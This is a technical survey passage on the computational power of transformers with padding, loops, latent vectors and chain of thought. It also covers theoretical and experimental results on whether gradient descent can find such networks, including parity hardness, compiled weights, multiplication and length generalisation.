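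A looped transformer adds depth without writing extra steps by running the same block of layers several times within one forward pass. Let TC^d be the class defined like TC0, but with circuit depth proportional to (log n)^d. In their work on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for every d ≥ 1, transformers with polynomial padding and about (log n)^d loops compute exactly TC^d. Their proof uses the padding to translate a problem into a circuit and the loops to evaluate that circuit layer by layer. Svete and colleagues found that constant precision gives AC^d, the corresponding class without threshold gates, and that the choice between softmax and averaging attention again makes no difference.

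A logarithmic number of loops is enough for the permutation task. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, construct a transformer for any regular language that repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and then runs nine more. For 1,024 items, this is 89 layers of computation with only 17 layers of weights. If every layer can have its own weights, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, so 29 layers handle 64 items. (The paper's introduction gives a length of 107 for 32 layers, but this formula requires 33.)

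Merrill and Sabharwal's method for directed graphs doubles the path length it can check in each round. For example, vertex j is within eight steps of vertex i if some vertex k is within four steps of i and j is within four steps of k. One padding token tests each triple (i, k, j), and attention then checks whether any k works. A graph with 1,000 vertices takes ten rounds, 38 layers and a billion padding tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal note that 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion vertices. The same construction would need about 10^28 padding tokens for such a graph, so the practical obstacle would be the number of padding tokens rather than depth.

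They also trained ordinary transformers to compose rearrangements of five objects, using only rearrangements made up of an even number of swaps. On the line they fitted to the results, models with 6 layers handled lists of up to about 23 items with at least 95% accuracy, and models with 24 layers handled up to about 310. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven items.

Ten loops can compute more than ten written tokens. Each loop updates the vectors at all positions, whereas ten tokens carry so little information that a circuit can try every possible chain of them.

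A transformer with (log n)^d loops can solve only problems in NC, the union of the classes TC^d. NC contains the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly, and most specialists believe that it is smaller than P. With polynomially many loops and enough padding, a transformer can solve any problem in P without writing intermediate tokens. Each position can hold one cell of a Turing machine's tape, and each loop can carry out one step of the machine, because a cell's next content depends only on that cell and its neighbours.

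### Feeding back activations

A model can also feed its final vector back as the next input instead of a token. Shibo Hao and colleagues trained a language model to do this in 2024 and called the method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". A vector can carry everything a token can, so the gate-by-gate and Turing machine constructions still work. Under the same assumptions as for tokens, transformers with polynomially many of these latent steps can therefore solve exactly the problems in P.

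A vector can also hold far more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536. This matters most for short chains. If the vectors can grow polynomially with the input, one vector can hold a table of which vertices in a graph have paths to which others, and a feedforward network can double the length of the paths covered at every step. For 1,000 vertices, this takes ten steps and vectors with a million entries. Even a model this wide stays inside TC0 if it writes tokens instead and takes only a logarithmic number of steps, and most specialists believe TC0 is too weak for the task. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave a related construction in which a two-layer transformer stores all the vertices reached so far in one vector. The number of steps it takes is the length of the longest shortest path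 in the graph.

The table summarizes the results for models with logarithmic precision, except where noted. "Text" means only that the intermediate results appear as tokens, which could be in a code people can't understand.

| Resource added | Class reached | Are intermediate results readable text? |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial padding | Exactly TC0 | No |
| About log n written tokens | Inside TC0 | Text |
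| About n written tokens | All regular languages and all linear-time problems; nothing that takes much more than n² time | Text |
| Polynomially many written tokens, same weights for every length | Exactly P | Text |
| Polynomially many written tokens, constant precision, separate position vectors for each length | Exactly P/poly | Text |
| Written tokens without any limit on number | Everything a Turing machine can recognize | Text |
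| About (log n)^d loops with polynomial padding, d ≥ 1 | Exactly TC^d | No |
| Polynomially many loops with polynomial padding | Exactly P | No |
| Polynomially many vectors fed back | Exactly P | No |

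## What theory says about whether training can find the network

A proof that some network computes a function doesn't show how to find the network's weights. Three kinds of theorem show that finding them can be hard, and people often mix them up. The first kind concerns fitting a network with a fixed architecture to a list of examples. The second uses cryptography to show that no efficient method can learn certain functions. The third applies only to gradient descent, the family of methods used to train nearly all neural networks, and covers functions that other methods learn easily.

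### Fitting a fixed network exactly

Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network with two hidden threshold gates, each of which takes all n input bits, and one output gate, which takes the outputs of the hidden gates. They proved that, given a list of inputs and desired outputs, deciding whether any weights make this network fit the whole list is NP-complete. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP.

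Their proof turns another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a list of training examples. Set splitting asks whether we can divide some items into two parts so that no listed subset falls entirely into one part. Take items 1, 2 and 3, with the listed subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The network must output 1 on 000, 110 and 011 (the empty input and one input for each subset) and 0 on 100, 010 and 001 (one input for each item). Putting items 1 and 3 in one part and item 2 in the other solves the splitting problem, and it also gives weights that fit the examples:

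- The first hidden gate fires when −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ ≥ −1/2, so it rejects 100 and 001.
- The second hidden gate fires when 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ ≥ −1/2, so it rejects 010.
- The output gate computes AND.

In the other direction, weights that fit the examples give a valid split. Some hidden gate must reject each single-item input, which sorts the items into two parts. Suppose one gate rejected every item in a listed subset. The gate accepts 000, so its threshold b is at most 0, and each of those items has a weight below b. The sum of these weights is then also below b, so the gate would reject the subset's own input, which is supposed to give 1. (Six further examples, on three extra input bits, rule out output gates other than AND.)

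This hardness depends on requiring a very small network. A lookup-table network with one hidden gate for each accepted input fits any consistent list of examples immediately. Blum and Rivest give an example that doesn't need such a large network. Training is also NP-complete for a version of their network with an XOR gate at the output. But a single threshold gate can fit the same examples if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time.

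With real-valued outputs, exact fitting can be harder still. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) proved in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* that it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. The problems that can be efficiently reduced to this one form the class ∃ℝ, named after the existential theory of the reals. This class contains NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger. Polynomials appear because a signal that passes through two connections is multiplied by both weights, so fitting a training example can require that w₁w₂ = 1. Some of these systems have only irrational solutions, so an algorithm can't simply try every possible answer.

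Abrahamsen and colleagues list three limits to their result: they chose the architecture to make training difficult, they require the exact minimum error, and they assume exact arithmetic. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) removed the first limit by proving the same result for fully connected ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs, according to the survey *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024). The other two limits matter more in practice, since people who train networks accept small errors and use rounded numbers.

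Abrahamsen and colleagues also suggest their theorem indicates that neural networks are more powerful than discrete structures such as grammars. That doesn't follow, because the theorem holds even when every unit has the identity activation, and such networks compute only weighted sums of their inputs plus a constant. A network can therefore be very hard to fit even if it computes only simple functions.

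### Functions that no efficient method can learn

A larger network can make it easy to fit the training examples, but the fit is useful only if the network also predicts the labels of new examples. The learner considered here receives random inputs labelled by an unknown function from a known class. It must predict the labels of new inputs using a polynomial amount of computation, and its predictor may take any form.

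Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved that an efficient learning algorithm for constant-depth threshold circuits could break well-known public-key cryptosystems, including RSA. The same holds for Boolean formulas and for machines with a fixed amount of memory. Their result allows the inputs to come from a distribution that makes learning hard. In 1993 Michael Kharitonov showed that formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits remain hard to learn even when the inputs are uniformly random, if factoring certain large numbers is hard.

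The pseudorandom functions behind the natural proofs barrier give a short version of the argument. In *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*, Naor and Reingold built such a family inside TC0. It is secure if factoring is hard, or if a standard problem behind Diffie–Hellman key exchange is. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that an efficient learner works for every function in TC0, and that its predictors are right on at least 51% of new inputs.
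2. Someone hands us a black box that contains either a function from the family, with a random secret key, or a truly random function. We query it on random inputs and pass the labelled examples to the learner.
3. If the box contains a function from the family, the learner succeeds, because the function is in TC0.
4. If the box contains a random function, the label of each unseen input is a fresh coin flip, so the predictor is right about half the time. With 128-bit inputs, a million examples cover only about one input in 2^108, so nearly every new input is unseen.
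5. We test the predictor on 100,000 new inputs. Chance alone moves the score by about 0.16 percentage points, so we can easily tell 51% from 50%.
6. We have now distinguished the family from random functions efficiently, which contradicts its security. So no such learner exists.

Feedforward networks of constant depth and polynomial size can compute every function in TC0. If certain cryptographic schemes are secure, no training method can efficiently learn all of these functions, even by training a larger network.

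The obstacle is computation rather than data. A 1,000-bit key selects one of 2^1000 functions. About 70,000 random examples are enough that, with 99% probability, every key consistent with all of them correctly labels at least 99% of inputs. But nobody knows an efficient way to find a consistent key.

### Why gradient descent misses parity

Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the loss, which measures the network's average error. Each step computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from one example or a small batch.

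Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, asked how much a gradient depends on the function being learned. They chose a secret subset of n input bits at random and labelled each input with the parity of the bits in that subset. There are 2^n possible subsets. Write the labels as +1 and −1, let h be the target and p the network's output, and take the loss to be half the squared error. The gradient for a weight w is then the average over all inputs of

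p(x)·∂p/∂w − h(x)·∂p/∂w.

Only the second term depends on the target, and its average is the correlation between h and the function ∂p/∂w. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. A single function can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated targets, because its squared correlations with all 2^n parities add up to its mean square. Averaged over the parities, the squared size of the target-dependent part of the gradient is therefore at most G²/2^n, where G² is the mean squared size of the gradient of p. The bound holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights.

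For n = 30 bits, the mean squared signal is at most 2^−30 G², about a billionth of G², so the signal's typical size is about G/32,768. The sampling error in a gradient estimated from m examples is roughly G/√m, so it takes about a billion examples to reduce the error to the size of the signal. For 100 bits, it would take about 2^100 examples.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, enough to compute any of these parities. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew. At around 30 bits, the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

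Yet parity is easy to learn by other means, because each example is a linear equation. Let vᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the secret subset and 0 if it doesn't. With three bits, suppose that 110 has odd parity, 011 has odd parity and 111 has even parity. Counting modulo 2, this gives

v₁ + v₂ = 1, v₂ + v₃ = 1, v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives v₃ = 1, so v₂ = 0 and v₁ = 1. In general, Gaussian elimination needs slightly more than n random examples. For 30 bits, 40 examples are enough to identify the subset with about 99.9% probability, and the calculation takes a few tens of thousands of bit operations.

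Gaussian elimination needs correct labels. If someone flips a small share of them at random, the equations contradict each other, and cryptographers believe the problem becomes hard for every method. Gradient descent fails on parity even when all the labels are correct.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) turned the calculation into a theorem about complete training runs. The theorem covers gradient descent on the exact average loss, for any polynomial-size network and any initial weights, if each step includes a tiny amount of random noise. For sufficiently large n, fewer than 2^(n/10) steps can't raise the accuracy above 1/2 + 2^(−n/10). This limit is too small to matter in practice at n = 30, where 2^(n/10) is only 8, but at n = 1,000 the theorem applies to any run of fewer than 2^100 steps.

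### Initial alignment

These results assume that the target is unknown. If we know in advance that we want the parity of all n bits, we can set the weights of the counting network by hand. But ordinary training starts from random weights, and symmetry then makes many fixed targets hard to learn too. If the initial weights are independent and identically distributed, no input bit has a special role at the start, so learning the parity of the first 15 of 30 bits is as hard as learning the parity of a random set of 15.

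This argument doesn't cover the parity of all the bits, because rearranging the bits leaves their parity unchanged. In *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022) proposed a measure that also applies to such functions. The initial alignment is the squared correlation between a unit's output and the target, averaged over random initial weights, for the unit where this average is largest.

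If a Boolean function's initial alignment shrinks faster than any power of 1/n, gradient descent provably fails on an extended version of the function. The extended version has n^(1+ε) input bits, for any fixed ε > 0, but only the original n bits affect the output.

The theorem covers fully connected networks of polynomial size, with independent random initial weights, trained for polynomially many steps of slightly noisy gradient descent. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues only conjecture that the parity of all n bits is unlearnable in this setting.

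An experiment in *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) is consistent with the conjecture. Abbe and Sandon drew grids of 13 × 13 squares, coloured each square black with probability 1/2, and trained a network with three hidden layers to determine whether the number of black squares was odd. The network learned the 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gaussian elimination could have solved the problem from about 180 of those training images.

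### Networks designed to be trained

Gradient descent can do much better if someone designs the initial weights. In the same 2020 paper that proves limits on gradient descent for parity, Abbe and Sandon proved that SGD with one example per step can learn any class of functions that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Their initial weights encode a learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, and the training updates serve as its memory. The same initial weights work for every target function in the class.

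The number of examples per step matters because averaging gradients over many examples blurs the details that a single example's gradient would reveal. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows how this effect depends on rounding. If each entry of the gradient is rounded to a multiple of 1/256, SGD with batches of fewer than 32 examples can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, given a suitable network and initial weights. With batches much larger than 65,536·log n, SGD can do no more than algorithms that see only approximate averages over the data, which can't learn parity. SGD's power at batch sizes between these limits is unknown.

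This universality theorem is another existence proof. It shows that any proof of a general limit on SGD must restrict the initial weights, the batch size or the precision. It isn't evidence that a randomly initialized network will behave like one with Gaussian elimination built in, and Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to use SGD this way.

### Sparse parities and intermediate steps

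Ordinary networks do learn parity when the secret subset is small. The bound on the gradient depends on the number of possible targets, and there are only 4,060 ways to choose three bits out of 30. With so few targets, the bound allows a typical signal of G/64 instead of G/32,768.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 network configurations on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. For every configuration, and for batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, at least one learning rate gave perfect test accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. Small transformers also succeeded, though less reliably with small batches. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, where n is the total number of bits and k is the number of relevant ones. This is close to the known limit for algorithms that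 see only noisy averages, since those algorithms need on the order of n^k queries. The scaling worsened on larger problems.

In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly. Barak and colleagues argue that training wasn't a random search, since that would sometimes succeed early and none of their runs did. Their analysis shows that the gradient slightly favours the relevant bits from the start, so the weights on those bits grow steadily even though the loss hardly changes until late in training.

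Intermediate labels can make a large parity easy to learn. If each example also gives the parity of two of the secret bits, the learner has only 435 pairs to consider when n = 30. It can then use that parity as a new input and combine it with another bit. Eran Malach proved in 2023 that very simple next-token predictors can learn any efficiently computable function from examples with suitable written steps. In 2024 Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in one gradient update if training supplies the correct intermediate parities.

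Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw a similar effect with images. Each example contained k pictures of a line, and the target was the parity of the number of lines sloping one way. Networks that also received a label for each picture learned much faster than networks that received only the final answer. With larger k, the networks without the extra labels made no progress in 20,000 steps, while the others trained for only 2,500 steps.

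However, the extra labels carry information about the answer. For a secret parity, only someone who already knows the subset can write those labels. These results explain why worked solutions are valuable training data, but they don't give a way to discover a hard function from its final outputs alone.

### Hard targets without bad local minima

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) shows that learning can be hard even without bad local minima. At such a minimum, every small change to the weights raises the loss, although much better weights exist elsewhere. Gradient descent getting stuck in one is a common explanation for failed training. The paper studies tree tensor networks, in which each node of a tree combines its inputs by multiplication and addition. These models can compute the parity of any subset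 of the bits, so the hardness results for gradient descent apply to them.

Furman and colleagues proved that for every target such a model can represent, a local minimum is global if no smaller weights produce the same outputs. Even without that condition, every point that isn't optimal has a path to lower loss along which the loss never rises.

The path can be almost flat. For the parity of n bits, Furman and colleagues describe a point where the gradient is zero and moving a small distance r lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). With 32 bits and r = 0.1, that limit is 10^−17 times the constant. Gradient descent could spend an extremely long time near such a point. The proof doesn't show that training usually passes close to it, and they only suggest that flat regions explain the hardness. But a proof that a model has no bad local minima doesn't guarantee that training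 will succeed in a reasonable time.

### Which functions the hardness results leave out

Cryptographic hardness results concern functions with a random secret key, and the parity results concern a random secret subset. Few practical tasks are like this. Abbe and Sandon (2018) contrast parity with image recognition. The objects in a photograph are related to whether it was taken outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network's output is likely to correlate somewhat with the colour of that pixel, which gives gradient descent an initial signal to improve on.

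Whether training can find a function also depends on the distribution of the inputs. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the weak-gradient result from parity to many other classes of functions, but makes an exception for carefully tuned input distributions. A secret parity of 15 bits out of 30 shows why. Suppose that each input bit is 1 with probability 10% instead of 50%, and that bits and labels are written as +1 and −1. The average product of the label with a bit is then about 0.044 if the bit belongs to the subset and 0.028 if it doesn't. A million examples are enough to identify the subset from these averages, even though the same function gives almost no signal on uniform inputs.

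So worst-case hardness is not evidence that training will fail to find a particular network. Training can also fail where no hardness proof applies. Abbe and Sandon measure how similar the possible targets are by the average squared correlation between two of them, and they prove that gradient descent fails when this average is tiny. When the average is larger, gradient descent can still fail on most of the targets. Suppose that a tenth of the possible targets always output 1, a tenth always output 0, and the rest are random functions. The average squared correlation is about 0.04, which is far too large for the theorem to apply, but no method can learn the random functions, which make up 80% of the targets.

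## How to test whether training finds a network known to exist

Hardness theorems rarely settle whether training will find a particular network, so researchers have to run experiments. A single failed run is weak evidence. The network may not exist, the data may not determine the function, the optimiser may get stuck, or the run may be too short. The following procedure helps to separate these causes:

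1. Write a solution down as weights.
2. Run the network with those weights and confirm that it works.
3. Train the same architecture from random weights, with many random seeds.
4. Train it again from the written weights, and from copies with some noise added.
5. Train it from random weights with extra labels for intermediate results.
6. Test every successful network on inputs longer than those in training.
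7. Compare what the trained and written networks compute internally.

### Writing the weights down

In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Some operations select positions and average values over them, as attention does, while others work on each position separately, as feedforward networks do. A RASP program for parity counts the positions that hold a 1, then takes the remainder after division by 2.

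Tracr, a compiler by David Lindner and colleagues, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It reserves part of each vector for every program variable and uses feedforward layers as lookup tables. The user has to choose a maximum input length, and the compiled network is proof of a solution only for inputs up to that length. Tracr also leaves out layer normalization, so someone who compiles a program and then trains a standard transformer is comparing two different architectures.

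In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) did the same for graph attention networks, in which each node of a graph holds a vector and updates it by attending to its neighbours. They compiled breadth-first search, which explores outward from a starting node, and the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths. In the compiled Bellman–Ford network, each node's vector has four entries: the distance from the start, whether the search has reached the node, the previous node on the path, and the node's own number. At each step, attention selects the neighbour that offers the shortest total distance. A network with about 500 parameters is enough.

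Saldyt and Kambhampati modified the standard architecture to make this easier. One change, a bias matrix that the compiled BFS network uses, ties the network to a fixed number of nodes. They say the changes aren't strictly necessary, but the compiled BFS network doesn't itself prove that the standard architecture can run BFS on graphs of every size.

### Confirming that the written network works

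A proof can contain a mistake or assume arithmetic that the computer doesn't do, so it's worth running the network. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (Mejri, 2026) gives weights for a network that draws conclusions from rules of the form "if a and b, then c", applying all the rules at every step. The network made no mistakes on 2,000 test cases with up to 504 statements. If the cases are a random sample, the error rate is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence.

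The network is correct only if it doesn't run for too long. Its smooth gates never close completely, so each step adds a tiny amount to every statement's value, and eventually the network marks everything as true. If at most ten rules share a conclusion, Mejri's theorem guarantees correct answers for about 360,000 steps. If up to a hundred do, it guarantees them for only 99 steps. Tests that stop after 32 steps would not reveal the problem.

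Mejri also added random noise to the weights and measured how much the network could tolerate. This helps with the later steps because it indicates how close training has to get to the original weights. Mejri notes that gradient descent is not guaranteed to find them.

### Training from random weights and from the solution

Saldyt and Kambhampati trained at least 128 networks for each algorithm on graphs with 4 to 16 nodes and tested them on larger graphs. They also included depth-first search (DFS), which follows one path as far as possible before backing up. By default, the training data included traces, which record the algorithm's intermediate states.

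| Algorithm and training data | Mean accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| BFS | 94.82% | 99.71% |
| BFS, traces visit one neighbour at a time | 92.90% | 95.61% |
| BFS, no traces | 98.74% | 100.00% |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.59% | 92.24% |
| Bellman–Ford, no traces | 90.14% | 91.80% |
| DFS | 11.82% | 21.04% |
| DFS, simplified traces | 11.66% | 20.75% |
| DFS, no traces | 16.49% | 20.61% |

The paper argues from these results that gradient descent is best at learning highly parallel algorithms, meaning those in NC, which includes BFS but probably not DFS. The experiments with altered traces make it unlikely that DFS fails just because its traces are longer or more complicated.

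The evidence for the general hypothesis is thin because it rests mainly on one pair of algorithms. Saldyt and Kambhampati don't present a compiled network for DFS, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from training and how much from the architecture. DFS networks reached about 99% on graphs of the sizes used in training, so they fit the data but failed to generalize to larger graphs.

The evidence that training misses an existing solution is better for Bellman–Ford. Saldyt and Kambhampati used 1,024 random seeds to train networks of the same minimal size as the compiled one. With the modified architecture, the average accuracy was 74.38% and the best was 88.77%.

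They then continued training from the compiled weights. Mean accuracy ended at about 81% in one set of runs and 82% in another, although the best runs reached 97.66% and 100%. The outcome depended heavily on the order of the training data. Training can damage a network that makes no mistakes because common loss functions keep falling as the probability of the right answer approaches 1, so there is usually still a gradient, and small batches make it noisy.

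Starting training at the known solution tests whether training stays there, and starting from noisy copies tests whether it can return. If training reaches the solution from nearby weights but never from random ones, the solution is stable but hard to find.

### Where a failure comes from

The written solution's loss is a benchmark for training. If a trained network's loss stays well above it, better weights exist and training has not found them.

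| Result | Likely cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss stays well above that of the written solution | Optimisation, or too little training | Longer runs, more seeds, other learning rates |
| Training loss is low, but the network fails on new inputs of the same length | Too little data to determine the function | More varied examples |
| The network succeeds at trained lengths but fails on longer inputs | It has learned a different function, or some position vectors are untrained | Random shifts of the positions during training |
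| Training moves away from the written solution | The solution is unstable under this training method | Smaller steps, larger batches |

Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers on eight-bit parity. The transformers did poorly even on their training examples, so more data would not have helped.

A run that is stuck is hard to distinguish from one that ended too early. The sparse-parity runs of Barak and colleagues improved only after a long plateau, so a flat accuracy curve doesn't prove that training has stopped making progress. One way to check is to measure how many training steps the task takes at several smaller sizes and extrapolate to the size that failed. If the failed run was much shorter than this estimate, the failure doesn't show whether longer training would succeed.

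### Multiplication with and without intermediate labels

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads to multiply four-digit numbers. The training set had 80,800 examples, about 0.1% of the possible pairs. After ordinary training on questions and answers, the model's accuracy was about 1%, even on the training examples.

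The same architecture reached 100% on 1,000 test problems with a method called implicit chain of thought. The training examples include all the written steps at first. After each pass through the data, the method removes eight more tokens from the beginning of the steps, until only the question and answer remain. The final model answers without writing any steps. Its success proves that suitable weights exist, so nobody has to construct them by hand to show this.

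Bai and colleagues also found a simpler method. They trained the model to predict the total of each column, including any carry, as well as the answer, and accuracy rose to 99%. For example, when we multiply 12 by 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. With the carry, the hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408. The totals 8, 10 and 4 determine every digit and carry.

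Because the same architecture succeeds with other training signals, expressivity can't explain the original failure. Poor performance on the training examples also rules out overfitting. Training for up to 60 passes through the data made no difference, and neither did using a 12-layer model. The ordinary model learned the first three digits and the last one but never the middle digits, which depend on the most products. Bai and colleagues conclude that it was stuck at a local optimum.

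Ordinary training doesn't always fail at multiplication, however. Bai and colleagues mention a model with two billion parameters that reached 95% accuracy. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, reports that Qiu and colleagues raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by combining changes such as reversing the order of the output digits and starting with shorter problems.

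Wei disputes the claim that multiplication is hard because each digit depends on distant parts of the input. He arranges the products of all pairs of bits in a grid, so that each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters, applied repeatedly to this grid, learned the steps from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It then solved every test problem correctly, with numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

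However, Wei's grid already contains the products of the bits, and training supplied the correct next state at every step, so Wei's model had much more help than the ordinary model Bai and colleagues trained. The result shows that the difficulty depends on the format, the architecture and the labels. This is compatible with Bai and colleagues' explanation of why an ordinary transformer got stuck. Transformers that Wei trained on the same grid learned single steps perfectly but failed on larger grids when they had to apply those steps repeatedly.

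### Sharp minima

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) explain why parity is hard for transformers even though suitable weights exist. Their explanation uses average sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For strings of 101 bits, this average is 101 for parity, about 8 for majority, and 1 for a function that copies the first bit.

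Attention takes averages, so in a string of 1,000 bits, flipping one bit may change an average by only 0.001. To compute parity, the transformer has to turn this small difference into the opposite answer. Layer normalization can magnify the difference because it divides by the spread of the values, which may be tiny, but it also magnifies the effect of small errors in the weights.

Hahn and Rofin measure this effect by adding a small random change to all the weights except the position vectors. They prove that, for a transformer whose outputs are always +1 or −1, the average squared change in the output is eventually at least about

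(average sensitivity) / n,

where n is the input length. The bound has a small correction that shrinks as the vectors get larger, and the theorem requires vectors with more than 12 times as many entries as the model has layers. For parity, the bound is close to 1, which is the squared change if every answer were replaced by 0. So for any fixed change in the weights, however small, inputs that are long enough will ruin the network's answers. For majority, the bound approaches 0 as n grows.

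A set of weights that computes parity on long strings therefore lies at a very sharp minimum of the loss, where a small change to the weights in almost any direction makes the network much worse. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with 10 random starts for each length. The minima for parity became sharper as the strings got longer, while those for majority stayed much flatter. In runs on 25 bits, sharpness rose suddenly as the loss fell to zero.

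These experiments also show that small transformers can sometimes learn parity on short strings, but not how often, because Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that failed to learn. The theorem covers encoders and very long inputs. It describes the shape of the loss rather than the path that training takes, so training might still reach a sharp minimum, even though it is hard to stay in one.

Writing out the intermediate steps removes the problem, because each running parity depends on only two tokens and so has bounded sensitivity. In Hahn and Rofin's experiment with this method, sharpness stayed low even for inputs of about 300 bits.

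### Shortcuts that fail on unusual inputs

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers to track the state of 19 automata, which are machines with a small fixed memory that read their input one symbol at a time. The tasks included parity and composing rearrangements of five objects. The inputs had 100 symbols and the transformers had 1 to 16 layers, so the transformers could not process one symbol per layer. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences from the same distribution. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell later in a run.

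This result probably differs from the failures on eight-bit parity because Liu and colleagues labelled the state after every symbol, so the model also saw the answers for all the short prefixes. When they hid most of these labels in the task with five objects, transformers often failed. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, still learned the task.

The parity models did much worse when the proportion of 1s differed from training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models count the 1s and then look up whether the count is odd, as in the RASP program. If each bit in a 100-bit string is set by a fair coin flip, more than 70 of them are 1s only about 16 times in a million, so a model trained on such strings has almost no chance to learn which of those high counts are odd.

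Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training, partly because the model had not been trained on the later positions. Shifting the positions randomly during training helped but did not give perfect accuracy. Models that output each state and had attention biased towards recent tokens kept perfect accuracy on the longer strings that Liu and colleagues tested.

A test at the training length would have missed all of these failures. The study used small models and is several years old, but in 2026 Kraus and colleagues found the same kind of failure in their experiments on longer inputs, described below.

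### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

Length generalisation means solving inputs longer than any in the training data. In 2025 Xinting Huang and colleagues proposed a way to predict it using C-RASP, a restricted relative of RASP. Andy Yang and David Chiang had introduced C-RASP the year before. Its programs can count earlier positions that satisfy a condition, compare these counts, and combine the results with AND, OR and NOT. A program for majority only has to compare the number of 1s with the number of 0s. Parity has no C-RASP program, because the language can't test whether a count is odd.

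Huang and colleagues proved their result for an idealized learner. For each training length n, the learner chooses among transformers that are correct on every input of length up to n, preferring simple ones. In these, attention depends on the distance between positions and ignores position information beyond a certain distance. If a task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer is also correct on longer inputs once n is large enough. A version of C-RASP whose programs can also refer to positions a fixed number of steps back covers transformers with position vectors.

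The theorem doesn't specify how large n must be, and gradient descent may not behave like the idealised learner. But the predictions have worked well so far. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have C-RASP programs and tend to fail on tasks that don't.

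### Why chain of thought loses power beyond training lengths

The proofs that written steps make a model more powerful show only that suitable weights exist. Kraus and colleagues studied what happens when the model must also learn from short chains of steps and stay correct on longer ones.

They consider chains in which a C-RASP program can work out each token from the text so far. They prove that, with a fixed vocabulary, every yes-or-no problem solvable this way is in TC0. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, no such chain can compose a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, even though a transformer with suitable weights can do so by writing one token per rearrangement.

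The difficulty in simulating a Turing machine with a transformer is that the transformer has to find the most recent symbol written in a given cell of the tape. This requires an address for the cell and a way to tell the latest entry from earlier ones. Counting how many times each symbol was written in the cell isn't enough, because the order matters. Writing 1 and then 0 leaves the cell at 0, while writing 0 and then 1 leaves it at 1, even though the counts are the same.

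Kraus and colleagues solve the problem with two changes to the text:

- Each input symbol and tape cell gets its own label, which they call a signpost token. The model can then find a cell by matching labels instead of calculating its position. Training starts the labels at random points in the list, so the model sees labels that it will need for longer inputs.
- The chain records changes instead of values. In the example above, the first sequence becomes "0 to 1, 1 to 0" and the second becomes "0 to 1". If there are as many changes from 0 to 1 as from 1 to 0, the cell is back at 0. If there is one more from 0 to 1, it holds 1.

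With these changes and a supply of signposts that grows with the input, the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine on inputs longer than those it was trained on. The number of tokens in the simulation grows only in proportion to the machine's running time plus the input length.

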